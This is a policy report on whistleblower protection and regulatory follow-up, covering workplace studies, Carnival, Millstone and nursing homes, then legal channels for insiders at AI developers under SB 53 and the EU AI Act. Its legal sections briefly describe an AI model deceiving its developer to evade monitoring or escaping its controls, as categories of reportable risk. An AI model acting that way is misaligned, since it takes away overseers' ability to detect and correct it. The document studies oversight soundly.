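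Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that complaints to the safety regulator about individual workplaces rose after benefits increased. Violations and penalties also rose, which suggests that many of the additional complaints were accurate rather than careless or malicious. The effects were concentrated in companies with weaker employee relations, internal controls and monitoring, where retaliation was more likely.

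This is better evidence than a survey about what people would do, because it records actual behaviour. But states do not raise benefits at random, and whatever leads a state to be more generous might also affect its workplaces or its workers' willingness to complain. This is less likely because the effect was concentrated in companies with poor employee relations, and a general change in the state's economy should have affected other companies too.

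Unemployment benefits also replace only wages. They don't help a worker whose colleagues shun her or whose name circulates among local employers, and Brown found that informal harms such as isolation and stress were more common than formal ones. An officer like Owen Syred could therefore still have good reason to keep quiet even if a state raised benefits. The study is about whether people report, so the increase in recorded violations doesn't show that workplaces became safer or that employers made lasting changes.

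### How one punishment can hide a relapse

After a regulator finishes its investigation, it depends largely on staff to learn that an abuse has started again. Suppose that guards resume beating detainees, that 20 colleagues know, and that each has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The regulator then has a 64 percent chance of receiving at least one report (1 minus 0.95 to the twentieth power). If the company sacked the person who made the first report, and this lowers each colleague's chance of reporting to 1 percent, the regulator's chance falls to 18 percent.

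The regulator would receive fewer reports in the second case and might take this as a sign of success. At Brook House, Syred had learned from colleagues' abuse to keep quiet, and G4S logged no whistleblowing reports while Tulley was filming.

Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, add that employees also stay silent because they are unsure whether regulators will investigate. A regulator can therefore discourage reports even if the employer does not retaliate. If it closes the first case without visible action, staff who are willing to take a risk may decide that reporting is pointless.

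*When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* concludes that workplaces become less safe when fear of immigration enforcement discourages workers from complaining. The study concerns physical hazards at ordinary workplaces, but detention centres and care homes also depend on staff to report dangers that inspectors rarely see.

Retaliation does not always silence people. Brown notes that a bad response often leads to further reports, and that someone punished by their employer may go public. Sacking a whistleblower might therefore bring the scrutiny the employer wanted to avoid. But this depends on the person who has already spoken up. The colleagues who still work there would be the ones to witness any return to wrongdoing, and they may be less willing to report it after seeing what speaking up can cost.

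Whistleblowers may stop providing information even after a successful retaliation claim. Sally McDow, the head of compliance in a division of an Australian energy company, told her superiors that other managers had asked her to falsify audit findings about environmental and legal risks. By her account, outside experts confirmed most of what she said, but the company called their review "not relevant" and kept it private. It dismissed her and, after 18 months, settled her retaliation claim in 2017. The payment compensated McDow but did not require the company to fix the risks she had reported. Protect, a British charity that advises whistleblowers, warns that confidentiality terms may make people who settle feel unable to keep raising the original concern. If the practice resumes, the person best able to recognise it may have left the organisation and believe they are not allowed to discuss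 it.

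## Which kinds of follow-up make change last?

After a regulator substantiates a report, it can fine the organisation, publicise the findings, keep inspecting, or restrict or close the business. It may also require an independent monitor to check compliance for a fixed period, or ask a court to supervise the organisation. Fines have a poor record in US nursing homes, where most of the worst performers improve and then relapse. The most encouraging case is the Millstone nuclear station in Connecticut, whose owner could not restart its reactors until it had changed how it treated workers who raised safety concerns. Even there, little evidence is available from more than a few years after the restart.

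### How a remedy could outlast the case

Some remedies work by deterring managers from resuming the practice, and their effect fades as scrutiny does. The penalised operator, for example, filled its vacant posts only while it was likely to be caught. Other remedies change the work itself, and these can last longer because they stay in place until somebody reverses them. Medicare's new payment formula closed a loophole whether or not hospitals still feared lawsuits.

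| Remedy | How it could outlast the case | How the effect could fade |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Managers remember the cost and expect a larger fine next time | The organisation treats fines as a running cost |
| Publicity | Workers, customers and other employers know what to look for | People forget |
| Repeat inspection | Managers can't tell when the next visit will come | Visits become rare or predictable |
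| Independent monitor | Staff learn new routines while somebody corrects them | The monitor leaves and the routines lapse |
| Court supervision | A judge can punish a broken condition without a new trial | The term ends |
| Operating restriction | The organisation has to show that it has changed before it can earn money normally | It corrects the problem just long enough to get the restriction lifted |
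| Loss of licence or contract | The operator can't resume the practice at that site | A successor keeps the staff, or residents move somewhere similar |

Regulators and courts often combine these remedies, so it is hard to tell which one worked. Researchers have isolated the effects of two of them, inspection and publicity, in studies of workplace safety.

### What one inspection achieves

California's workplace safety agency randomly chooses some of the workplaces it inspects. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) used a design close to a clinical trial, comparing 409 randomly chosen workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but didn't.

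Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the inspected workplaces had 9 percent fewer injuries than the uninspected ones and 26 percent lower costs for compensating injured workers. If the uninspected group had 100 injuries costing $1,000 each, the inspected group would have had 91 costing about $813 each. Inspections may therefore have prevented serious injuries in particular. The researchers found no sign that inspected employers cut jobs, lost sales or were more likely to go out of business.

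The agency chose at random which workplaces to inspect, so the uninspected ones were just as likely to have had an unusually bad year. Regression to the mean therefore can't explain the difference.

The result is good evidence that an official visit can reduce harm, but weaker evidence on how long the benefit lasts, because a benefit can be fading and still show up in an average. An inspector can also see an unguarded saw, and the safety guard the employer then fits may stay there for years, whereas detention staff who beat detainees can stop when an inspector arrives and start again when the inspector leaves.

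### What one press release achieves

In 2009 OSHA, the federal safety agency, began sending press releases to local media and trade publications when it fined a workplace at least $40,000 for breaking safety rules, according to Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'* (2020). An employer fined $39,000 has probably broken the rules about as badly as one fined $41,000, but only the second would get a press release.

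Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff to estimate the effect of publicity. After a press release about one workplace, other workplaces complied substantially better with safety rules and had fewer injuries. Johnson, who also worked on the California study, calculated that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

OSHA still needs inspectors, because it has to inspect a workplace before it can publicise violations there, and the threat of publicity would soon disappear if it stopped inspecting. The figure of 210 measures only general deterrence, so it does not show whether the employer named in the press release reformed for good.

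Johnson's evidence suggests that employers complied to avoid costly reactions from their workers. He told the American Economic Association that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers might reduce the effect. It could also be weaker in detention centres and care homes, where most of the people at risk are not workers. Detainees who hear about a beating at another centre cannot demand higher pay or leave, as warehouse staff might after reading about a dangerous forklift.

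Neither study examined whistleblower reports. Levine and colleagues provide evidence for one step in the argument, that inspections reduce harm at the inspected site, and Johnson provides evidence for another, that publicity about one site improves conduct at others. Neither shows that a worker's report leads to an inspection or a press release, or that the reported practice does not return.

### Carnival under court supervision

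Carnival Corporation owns several cruise lines, including Princess. In August 2013 a newly hired engineer on the *Caribbean Princess* told the British coastguard agency that the crew had used a "magic pipe" to pump untreated oily waste into the sea. The agency passed the evidence to the US Coast Guard, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Line Ordered to Pay $40 Million for Illegal Dumping*.

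The ship had discharged about 4,227 gallons off the English coast while engineers ran clean seawater through the monitoring equipment to create a false record. When senior engineers suspected that someone had told the authorities, they dismantled the pipe and told the crew to lie, but the whistleblower had already photographed the pipe. Inspectors searched the ship in England and again when it reached New York. Investigators found that the ship had been making illegal discharges since 2005 and that four other Princess ships had also broken the rules.

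In 2016 Princess agreed to plead guilty to seven felonies. In April 2017 Judge Patricia Seitz sentenced the company to pay $40 million and serve five years' probation, and awarded the engineer $1 million. All of Carnival's cruise lines that used US ports had to follow an environmental compliance plan, with independent audits and a court-appointed monitor. By then Princess had upgraded the equipment that separates oil from water on every ship.

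| Date | What supervision caught | Response |
|---|---|---|
| April 2017 to April 2018 | More than 800 incidents across the fleet | Seitz published the monitor's report |
| December 2017 | Undisclosed teams preparing ships for independent audits | Seitz told the company to stop and ordered extra inspections |
| 2019 | Six probation violations, including a second programme of undisclosed visits | A $20 million penalty and 15 more audits a year |
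| October 2021 | Continued lack of an independent office for internal investigations | A guilty plea in January 2022, a $1 million fine and a restructured office |

In its first annual report, the monitor said Carnival had cooperated well and fixed the problems that led to the 2017 settlement, according to Business Insider. But the company's ships had illegally discharged more than half a million gallons of treated sewage, other waste water, oil and food waste in the year the report covered, the Miami Herald reports. The dumping that the engineer reported may therefore have stopped while other illegal discharges continued. The count of 800 doesn't show whether pollution was rising or falling, because nobody had watched the fleet so closely before.

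Carnival's undisclosed visits to ships before audits were a more serious failure of supervision. One purpose was to avoid bad findings by the auditors, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Princess Cruise Lines and its Parent Company Plead Guilty*. An auditor who arrives after such a visit sees a ship prepared for the audit and may learn little about how it normally operates. In December 2017, Seitz ordered the visits to stop, but the company soon started another undisclosed programme. Carnival also admitted in 2019 that staff had falsified environmental training records on two ships and that the *Carnival Elation* had deliberately discharged plastic off the Bahamas.

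The 2022 violation matters most for the next whistleblower, because a worker who reports dumping internally depends on the company's investigators. Those investigators could not decide what their investigations covered, and managers influenced and delayed their drafts. The monitor and the outside auditor blamed "a culture that seeks to minimize or avoid information that is negative", in a letter quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Princess Cruise Lines Pleads Guilty to Second Revocation of Probation*. By then the company had been under supervision for more than four years, and they had criticised its investigations since the first year.

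The plea agreement made Carnival's investigative office report directly to a board committee, let the office start its own investigations and limited managers' power to remove its head. These changes could outlast the monitor because they would stay in place unless the board deliberately undid them. The agreement also set penalties of $100,000 a day for the first ten days after a missed deadline and $500,000 a day after that. A 30-day delay would cost $11 million, eleven times the fine for the violation itself.

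After the probation ended, Seitz (2022) wrote to the US Sentencing Commission that the case had shown how limited a judge's tools are when a company breaks its conditions. She had made Carnival's chairman and chief executive attend hearings, but regretted that she could not send top executives to jail, according to The Maritime Executive's *Voyage Planning, Equipment Failures Cause Carnival's Pollution Woes*. Florida Bulldog (2022) points out that the company paid the fines, so the managers responsible did not have to.

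Carnival's final report to the court described five years of diligent improvement. In their own final report, prosecutors objected that Carnival had not mentioned its numerous violations (U.S. government, 2022). Prosecutors had an interest in crediting the court's pressure, but the violations were on record, and a company that omits them seems less likely to guard against repeating them. The court-appointed monitor finished work in April 2022 (Court Appointed Monitor, 2022). Until then, supervisors had observed Carnival while it knew they were watching, so their findings can't show how it behaved after they left.

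### Millstone's reactors stayed shut

Employees at Millstone, a nuclear plant owned by Northeast Utilities, had raised safety concerns that managers handled badly. Separate investigations by the owner, an outside contractor and the NRC found that safety problems had built up because workers feared retaliation for reporting them, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), an advocacy group that often criticises the nuclear industry. In 1996 the reactors were shut down, and the NRC issued two orders that set conditions for restarting them.

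The first order, in August, required independent checks that the company had found and corrected faults in the plant's design. The second, in October, barred the company from restarting any reactor until it had given the NRC a plan for resolving employees' safety concerns and making sure that people could raise them without fear. The company also had to hire an independent third party to oversee the plan, according to a later NRC staff paper (1998). The company proposed the overseer, and the NRC had to approve the choice.

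The second order is unusual because it treated the handling of reports as a safety problem in its own right. The NRC could have ordered the company only to repair the faults that workers had identified, but an NRC (1996) review had concluded that problems with employee concerns continued mainly because of the work environment and management failures. If workers had still been afraid to report faults, the company would probably have missed the next one, even after repairing every fault it knew about.

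The NRC also fined the company $2.1 million, a record at the time, but the shutdown cost far more. The owner had to pay for repairs while the closed reactors earned nothing, and this nearly bankrupted it, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. The owner could not treat the shutdown as a running cost, and the losses would continue until it satisfied the regulator.

Daily work at Millstone changed along with the new procedures. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Virginia Power, another nuclear operator, sent employees from its North Anna plant to coach Millstone's workers and created the post of assistant manager for safety. New colleagues can show people how a plant runs when staff are free to raise problems, which is hard to learn from a written policy.

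Unit 3 restarted in 1998. In January 1999, *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* (Travers, 1999) gave the NRC's commissioners the staff's assessment and recommended closing the October order. One commissioner, Merrifield, agreed because the company had completed the required actions and objective evidence showed that its handling of concerns had improved since the restart. The record of the vote (NRC, 1999) shows that he also relied on the company's plan to keep paying for independent audits after the order ended. The commissioners approved the restart of Unit 2 that April, about two and a half years after the October order.

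Some questions about the earlier treatment of workers remained unsettled. On 28 January 1999 the NRC's chairman ordered an independent review of dismissals at Millstone in 1996, according to the NRC's *Independent Review of Millstone Firings Ordered* (1999). The NRC's inspector general had questioned how the agency handled concerns that the company had dismissed two or more of the workers for speaking up. Employees could reasonably have wondered whether the new system would have protected those colleagues.

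There is much less evidence about later years. Dominion Energy, which now owns Millstone, said in 2021 that the plant still had an employee concerns programme and that workers could also go directly to the NRC (The Day's *Millstone's 2020 safety performance reviewed by Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2021)). This shows the programme survived for more than 20 years, but it is the owner's account, and a programme can exist without workers trusting it. Interviews like those the NRC held at Saint Lucie would be a better test. Even if workers said they trusted the programme, it would be unclear how much of that was due to the 1996 order and how much to the new owner.

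### Nursing homes that improve and relapse

US nursing homes provide a much larger sample for studying what happens when scrutiny ends. State agencies inspect them for the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that pays for much of their residents' care. Inspectors also investigate complaints, but the figures below aren't limited to failures reported by whistleblowers.

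*Nursing Homes* (2007), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, followed 63 homes with a history of harming residents. Between the 2000 and 2005 fiscal years, almost half of them corrected their faults and then failed a later inspection, and eight did this at least seven times. The auditors had picked the homes for their bad records, so the result doesn't describe nursing homes in general.

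Homes could easily bear or avoid the sanctions. The median fine for failures that put nobody in immediate danger was $350 to $500 a day, although the law allowed up to $3,000. Homes did not have to pay during an appeal, which could take years. CMS could also refuse to pay for new residents, but it usually gave homes three months to correct the problem first. A home that improved within that time escaped the sanction, even if it relapsed afterwards.

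CMS had a tougher policy for homes that repeatedly harmed residents, but a second serious failure triggered an immediate sanction only if the home had corrected the first. For example, if inspectors found two injuries from neglect two weeks apart, the home might escape an immediate sanction for the second because it had not yet fixed the first problem. Inspectors cited the 63 homes 444 times for harming residents, but only 69 cases called for immediate sanctions, and GAO found no record of a sanction in 15 of those.

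The Special Focus Facility programme, which currently covers the worst nursing homes, has not solved the problem. It has 88 places in a country with more than 15,000 homes, according to Tampa Bay 28's *Tampa Bay nursing homes cited for critical violations*. Inspectors visit homes in the programme at least every six months, about twice as often as others. A home graduates after two consecutive standard inspections without a serious deficiency, provided complaint inspections find none either.

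HHS OIG's *CMS's Special Focus Facility Program for Nursing Homes* (2025) reports that 318 (64 percent) of the 495 homes that graduated from the programme between 2013 and 2022 had a serious deficiency within three years. Among the homes that relapsed, inspectors cited 22 percent for failing to meet requirements on preventing abuse. Seventeen graduates did so badly that states put them back in the programme. The final relapse rate will probably be higher than 64 percent, because some of the other 177 homes had not yet been out of the programme for three years.

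Some of these homes may never have improved, because a home can pass two inspections in a row by luck. For example, if a home's care never changes and it has a 60 percent chance of passing any one inspection, it has a 36 percent chance of passing two in a row and graduating (0.6 squared). After graduation it has only a 22 percent chance of passing the next three (0.6 cubed), so it will probably seem to relapse.

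CMS relied mainly on fines. Among homes that received any enforcement remedy during the programme, 86 percent received a fine, with a median of $9,750. Only 37 percent received a directed plan of correction, which can require a home to hire a consultant or find the root cause of a failure, and 15 percent had to train their staff. CMS used state-appointed monitors at 12 homes and temporary managers at three. But only 161 of the 318 homes that relapsed had received any enforcement remedy during the programme, so the relapse rate reflects the results of the whole programme rather than of fines alone.

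Staffing was the clearest difference between the homes that kept their improvements and those that didn't. Three years after graduation, the homes that kept them provided 3.87 hours of nursing per resident per day, and the others provided 3.56. In a home with 100 residents, that is a difference of 31 hours a day, or almost four eight-hour shifts. More staff may have kept the care good, but well-run homes may also find it easier to keep their staff, and a richer owner could explain both the staffing and the care.

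A federal rule issued in 2024 would have required at least 3.48 hours, which is below the average in both groups, so the typical relapsing home would not have had to hire anyone. A court struck down that minimum in April 2025. The Trump administration later eliminated the staffing standards altogether, according to the Senate Finance Committee Minority Staff's *Republicans' Plot Against Nursing Home Residents and Families* (2026), a Democratic report that is openly hostile to the administration.

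In October 2022 CMS announced that it would monitor homes for three years after they graduated from the programme and might punish those that relapsed more severely. The inspector general's data ended too early to test this change. CMS rejected two recommendations from the 2025 report, that it use more remedies other than fines and that it consider who owns a home. HHS OIG closed both in 2026, although CMS had not carried them out. Ownership matters because one company can run many bad homes. Seven owners each had at least 10 percent of their homes in the programme between 2015 and 2022, compared with 4.1 percent across all owners.

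### What the longer-lasting cases share

Millstone and the nursing homes that kept their improvements are the best available examples of lasting change, though neither is proof. Both did more than adopt a policy. Millstone's owner changed how the plant handled concerns and brought in people from a better-run plant, and the successful nursing homes had more staff on duty. Outsiders also checked whether Millstone's workers felt free to speak up, and the company promised further outside audits after the order ended.

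Carnival shows that these features are not enough. It had new equipment, independent auditors, a monitor and a judge who called its executives to court, and it still violated its probation in ways that involved its top executives. Carnival had already pleaded guilty in 2002 to falsifying records to hide pollution from six ships. It was still on probation for that, with an environmental compliance plan, when the *Caribbean Princess* began dumping waste in 2005, according to The Maritime Executive. That plan covered only specific vessels, which may explain why it did not prevent the dumping. The plan that began in 2017 covered every Carnival line that used US ports, so the same kind of gap can't explain the later violations.

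The most obvious difference between Carnival and Millstone is whether they could keep operating. Carnival's ships sailed throughout its probation, so it could earn money and pay for violations as they came to light. Millstone's reactors stood idle until its owner convinced the NRC to let them restart. That restriction may have been decisive at Millstone, but many of the nursing homes in GAO's study relapsed even though they too faced a restriction, the threat of losing payment for new residents.

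The homes could escape that threat much more easily. They could correct a deficiency within three months, while Millstone's owner spent about two and a half years under the October order before Unit 2 could restart. Few managers can keep up a pretence for that long, and by then the new routines may have become normal. A regulator can't empty a care home for two and a half years, but it could stop the home from taking new residents until the home had kept enough staff on duty for a year.

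## Which legal channels can insiders at AI developers use?

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report that someone has broken a rule. An insider at an AI developer may see something dangerous that no rule forbids, such as a company cutting its safety tests on a new model from six weeks to one. California has a law that partly fills this gap, and the European Union protects people who report breaches of its AI Act. People who work for a contractor are much better protected under the EU rules than under California's law.

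Business groups in California argued that whistleblower protection should stay tied to illegal conduct. California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill for the state Assembly, quotes a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations. The groups wrote that existing law is clear about which reports it protects, while AI researchers may disagree about what counts as a risk. That clarity helps employers and workers, but tying protection to illegal conduct leaves few reports protected in a field with few rules.

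Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, said it would protect reports about "a safety practice that may not violate the law". He called this a bold new step, but San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* points out that workers in aviation, car manufacturing and rail already had such protection. Employees of US federal contractors have it too.

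### What a worker can report under SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*. It applies to "frontier developers", which are companies that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

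*Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) gives special protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a loss of control over a model that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. An employee who tests whether a model can escape its controls would qualify, but a software engineer who discovered by chance that it could might not.

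A covered employee can report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
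- carry out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A covered employee can also report a breach of the act's transparency rules, which may be the more useful ground for a report. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and then follow it. If it commits in the framework to testing every new model for hacking ability, skipping the test breaks the law even if no other rule requires it. But the developer writes its own framework, and if it promises less, its staff have less to report, though it must publish a justification within 30 days of any material change.

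Under SB 53, a covered employee may report a foreseeable risk if she has reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. The text therefore doesn't support the San Francisco Public Press's report that the law mostly protects people only after harm has occurred. The requirement of actual injury appears in the definition of some critical safety incidents, which determines who counts as a covered employee. The newspaper is right that the law is narrow, because a practice that might kill 20 people falls below the threshold unless it also breaks the transparency rules or threatens enough property.

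### Where a Californian report goes

The law protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the worker, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. It doesn't list journalists, and because it doesn't define "federal authority", it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts.

Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share each report and its response with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in it.

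Once a worker shows that her report contributed to a punishment, SB 53 puts the burden of proof on the developer, as US law does with federal contractors. A court can also grant a temporary order while the case continues, and must consider how the alleged retaliation affects other employees' willingness to speak. The order stays in force during an appeal. Such an order could help someone like Dawn Wooten, who waited more than two years without a decision on her complaint.

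SB 53 does much less about the practice that the worker reported. The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, for example for failing to follow its own framework. A company with annual revenue of $5 billion takes in that much in under two hours. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million. The act does not let the attorney general make a developer pause a model or restore a safeguard. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, which would have given outsiders a regular chance to notice that a practice had resumed.

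From January 2027 the attorney general must publish an annual summary of the covered employees' reports that the office has reviewed. It will contain only anonymised, aggregated information, and must omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or a worker's confidentiality. The law doesn't require the summary to state how many reports were accurate or what the developers changed. A summary that gave only the number of reports would be even less informative than the CQC's figures. The reports themselves are exempt from California's public records law, but the attorney general may pass them to legislators, the governor or other agencies.

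The Institute for Law & AI argued that how the government handles a disclosure may matter even more than protecting the person who made it. It suggested a dedicated hotline or office for AI disclosures. SB 53 instead lets covered employees use the state's existing whistleblower hotline. The act also sets no deadline for the attorney general to reply, so a worker may hear nothing from the state, even though she can expect monthly updates from the company she reported.

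### Why contractors lost their protection

An earlier version of SB 53 protected contractors as well as employees, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A later analysis lists "Removal of contractors from whistleblower protections" among the September 2025 amendments. This is a large exclusion, because contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, the San Francisco Public Press reports.

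The amendment also went against expert advice. Governor Gavin Newsom had commissioned a study after vetoing a stronger AI bill in 2024. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) called whistleblower protection a key way to make the industry more transparent. The San Francisco Public Press reports that the study's panel recommended protecting employees, contractors and third parties.

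Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, told the newspaper that AI companies feared losing trade secrets and facing unfair accusations if too many people had protection. The fear about trade secrets would be a good reason to limit protection for leaks to the press, but it is a weaker reason to exclude contractors from a channel to the attorney general, whose office can keep the reports confidential.

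Some contractors' staff may still qualify. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) raises the possibility that they are covered by California's broad rules on who counts as an employee and when two companies jointly employ someone. A worker who relied on this might learn whether she had protection only after losing her job.

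Employees outside the safety teams can still rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects people who report violations of law, including violations of SB 53. It would cover a salesperson who told the authorities that her employer had published a false safety statement, but not one who reported a dangerous practice that was legal.

### Reporting a breach of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that supply general-purpose AI models in Europe. Article 87 applies the EU's general whistleblower law, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), to breaches of the act (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*). Koivula and Koch explain that the Directive has explicitly covered reports of these breaches since 2 August 2026. Earlier reports could gain protection only if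 they also concerned another field the Directive lists, such as product safety or data protection.

The Directive protects almost everyone who learns of a breach through work, including employees, self-employed people, shareholders, trainees, job applicants, former workers and "any persons working under the supervision and direction of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers". To qualify, a person needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and within the Directive's scope.

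Under the Directive, a breach can be an unlawful act or one that complies with the wording of the rules but defeats their purpose. The Directive therefore protects reports about some evasions, but not reports about dangers that the AI Act does not cover. SB 53 goes further, at least for the few people it covers and the catastrophes it defines. Koivula and Koch also think it is unclear whether EU protection extends to risks that arise only from a developer's internal use of a model. Much of what worries insiders could happen during internal use, before any customer has access.

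A worker can report to the company, to a national authority, or to both, and does not have to try the company first. A national authority normally has seven days to acknowledge the report and three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases, and must eventually tell her the outcome of any investigation. She can also go public in some cases, such as when the authority fails to act in time or the danger is imminent. Koivula and Koch warn that countries have legislated for this last option differently, often with restrictions.

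The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened its own whistleblower channel in November 2025 (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). People with a professional connection to a model's provider, including contractors, can use it. They can stay anonymous while they report in any EU language, attach documents, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The Directive gives people who report to EU bodies the same protection as those who report to a national authority.

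The AI Act gives the Commission stronger powers than California's attorney general has under SB 53. The Commission can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model itself. It can then ask the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers don't guarantee that officials will use them, so the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders, is too confident when it writes that the Commission's AI Office "will investigate and rectify any breaches".

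Koivula and Koch explain that EU law protects whistleblowers from retaliation only if it governs their professional relationship, through their location or their contract. An engineer in San Francisco with a Californian contract could contact the AI Office about a model sold in Europe, but she would have to rely on anonymity for protection.

### The bill in Congress and the laws of other states

A federal law would reduce these differences within the United States. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in May 2025, and the Senate referred it to its health, education and labor committee. It was still there in June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026), and Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated that August, does not list it among enacted laws.

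*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) compares the bill of the same name with good practice elsewhere. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. They could report to Congress, the attorney general, a regulator, a law enforcement agency or someone with authority inside the company. A worker who proved retaliation could get their job back, with double back pay.

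Gitau and colleagues support the bill but object to its wording about an appropriate response. They argue that a whistleblower might have to show both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly, and the company could point to almost any action as its response. They also note that the bill covers violations of federal but not state law, although California, New York, Colorado and Illinois have passed or are considering AI laws. The federal bill would not protect an employee who reported a breach of SB 53's transparency rules unless she could also show a federal violation or a qualifying danger.

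Double back pay may come to much less than twice an engineer's lost pay, because the bill doesn't specify whether courts should count equity. Gitau and colleagues report that engineers at Anthropic have a median pay of about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity, based on figures that employees supplied. If a court doubled only the cash part, an engineer would receive between 86 and 112 percent of her normal annual pay for each year out of work. She might also lose equity from earlier years that had not yet vested.

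New York's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of advanced AI models, relies on the state's existing law to protect whistleblowers, according to the San Francisco Public Press. That law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It has no threshold of 50 casualties, so an employee in New York could report a smaller danger than SB 53 covers.

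### Securities law and the White House accord

Insiders can also report that a company has misled its investors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud against shareholders. Gitau and colleagues explain that in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* the Supreme Court extended this protection to employees of those companies' contractors. A tester employed by a contractor could therefore be protected if a publicly traded developer told shareholders that it had completed a safety test and she reported that it had not.

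This protection depends on the company being public, and several AI developers have raised their money privately. The SEC can still investigate a private company that deceives investors, and its Rule 21F-17 bars anyone from impeding people who want to contact the agency, for example with a confidentiality agreement. The AI Whistleblower Initiative advises US insiders to ask a lawyer whether they qualify for the SEC's protection. If a company takes a serious risk and investors know about it, there may be no fraud to report. The business groups that opposed SB 53 were therefore misleading when they wrote that Sarbanes-Oxley protects people who report safety violations or public dangers.

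In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An external auditor could help a worker who doesn't trust her managers, but the accord gives her no legal claim if the company dismisses her for talking to the auditor.

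| Route | Who has protection | What they may report | Who may receive it | What the recipient can order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers' employees who work on critical safety risks | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of the act | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers |
| EU Directive and AI Act | Employees, contractors' staff, former workers and others under EU law | Breaches of the AI Act, including evasions | The company, national authorities, the AI Office, sometimes the public | The Commission can seek changes to a model or its withdrawal, and impose fines |
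| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Current and former employees, independent contractors | Federal violations and dangers the company handled badly | Managers, regulators, law enforcement, Congress | No new powers over AI models |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Employees of public companies and of their contractors | Fraud against shareholders | Managers, federal agencies, Congress | The SEC can seek penalties for fraud, but doesn't regulate AI safety |
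| White House accord | Nobody has enforceable protection | – | – | Nothing that a court could enforce |

### A contractor sees the monitoring switched off

Suppose a tester in San Francisco works for a firm of 60 people, which a large developer pays to examine its newest model. In its published framework, the developer promises to run automated monitoring whenever its staff use the model. The tester sees in the logs that engineers switched the monitoring off for nine days to speed up an experiment, though nobody was hurt.

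The developer has probably broken SB 53, because it did not follow its own framework. But the tester works for another company, so she is not a covered employee unless a court decides that the developer jointly employs her. The developer doesn't have to let her use its anonymous reporting channel. Section 1102.5 may protect her if her own firm dismisses her for telling the attorney general about the violation. It is less likely to protect her if the developer asks the firm to send a different tester or ends the contract.

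The tester can still write to the attorney general, and the office could sue the developer. The office would not have to reply to her or include her report in its annual summary, which covers only reports from covered employees. California's Office of Emergency Services accepts reports from the public about critical safety incidents, but nine days without monitoring would not count as one unless it led to harm or the model had deceived its developer. If she had been on the developer's safety team, she could have used the company's channel or gone to the attorney general with full protection under SB 53.

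Suppose she does the same job in Berlin under a German contract, and the developer sells the model in Europe. The Directive covers her as someone working under a contractor's direction. Her firm is large enough that it must have an internal channel, and the developer can choose whether to open its own to contractors' staff. She could skip both and send the logs to a national authority or, anonymously, to the AI Office.

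Her report would need a link to the AI Act, because breaking a promise in a Californian framework is not in itself a breach of EU law. The Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. If the developer relied on the monitoring to meet this duty, she would have reasonable grounds to report that it was switched off. The developer might reply that the experiment was internal, and she would face the uncertainty that Koivula and Koch describe.

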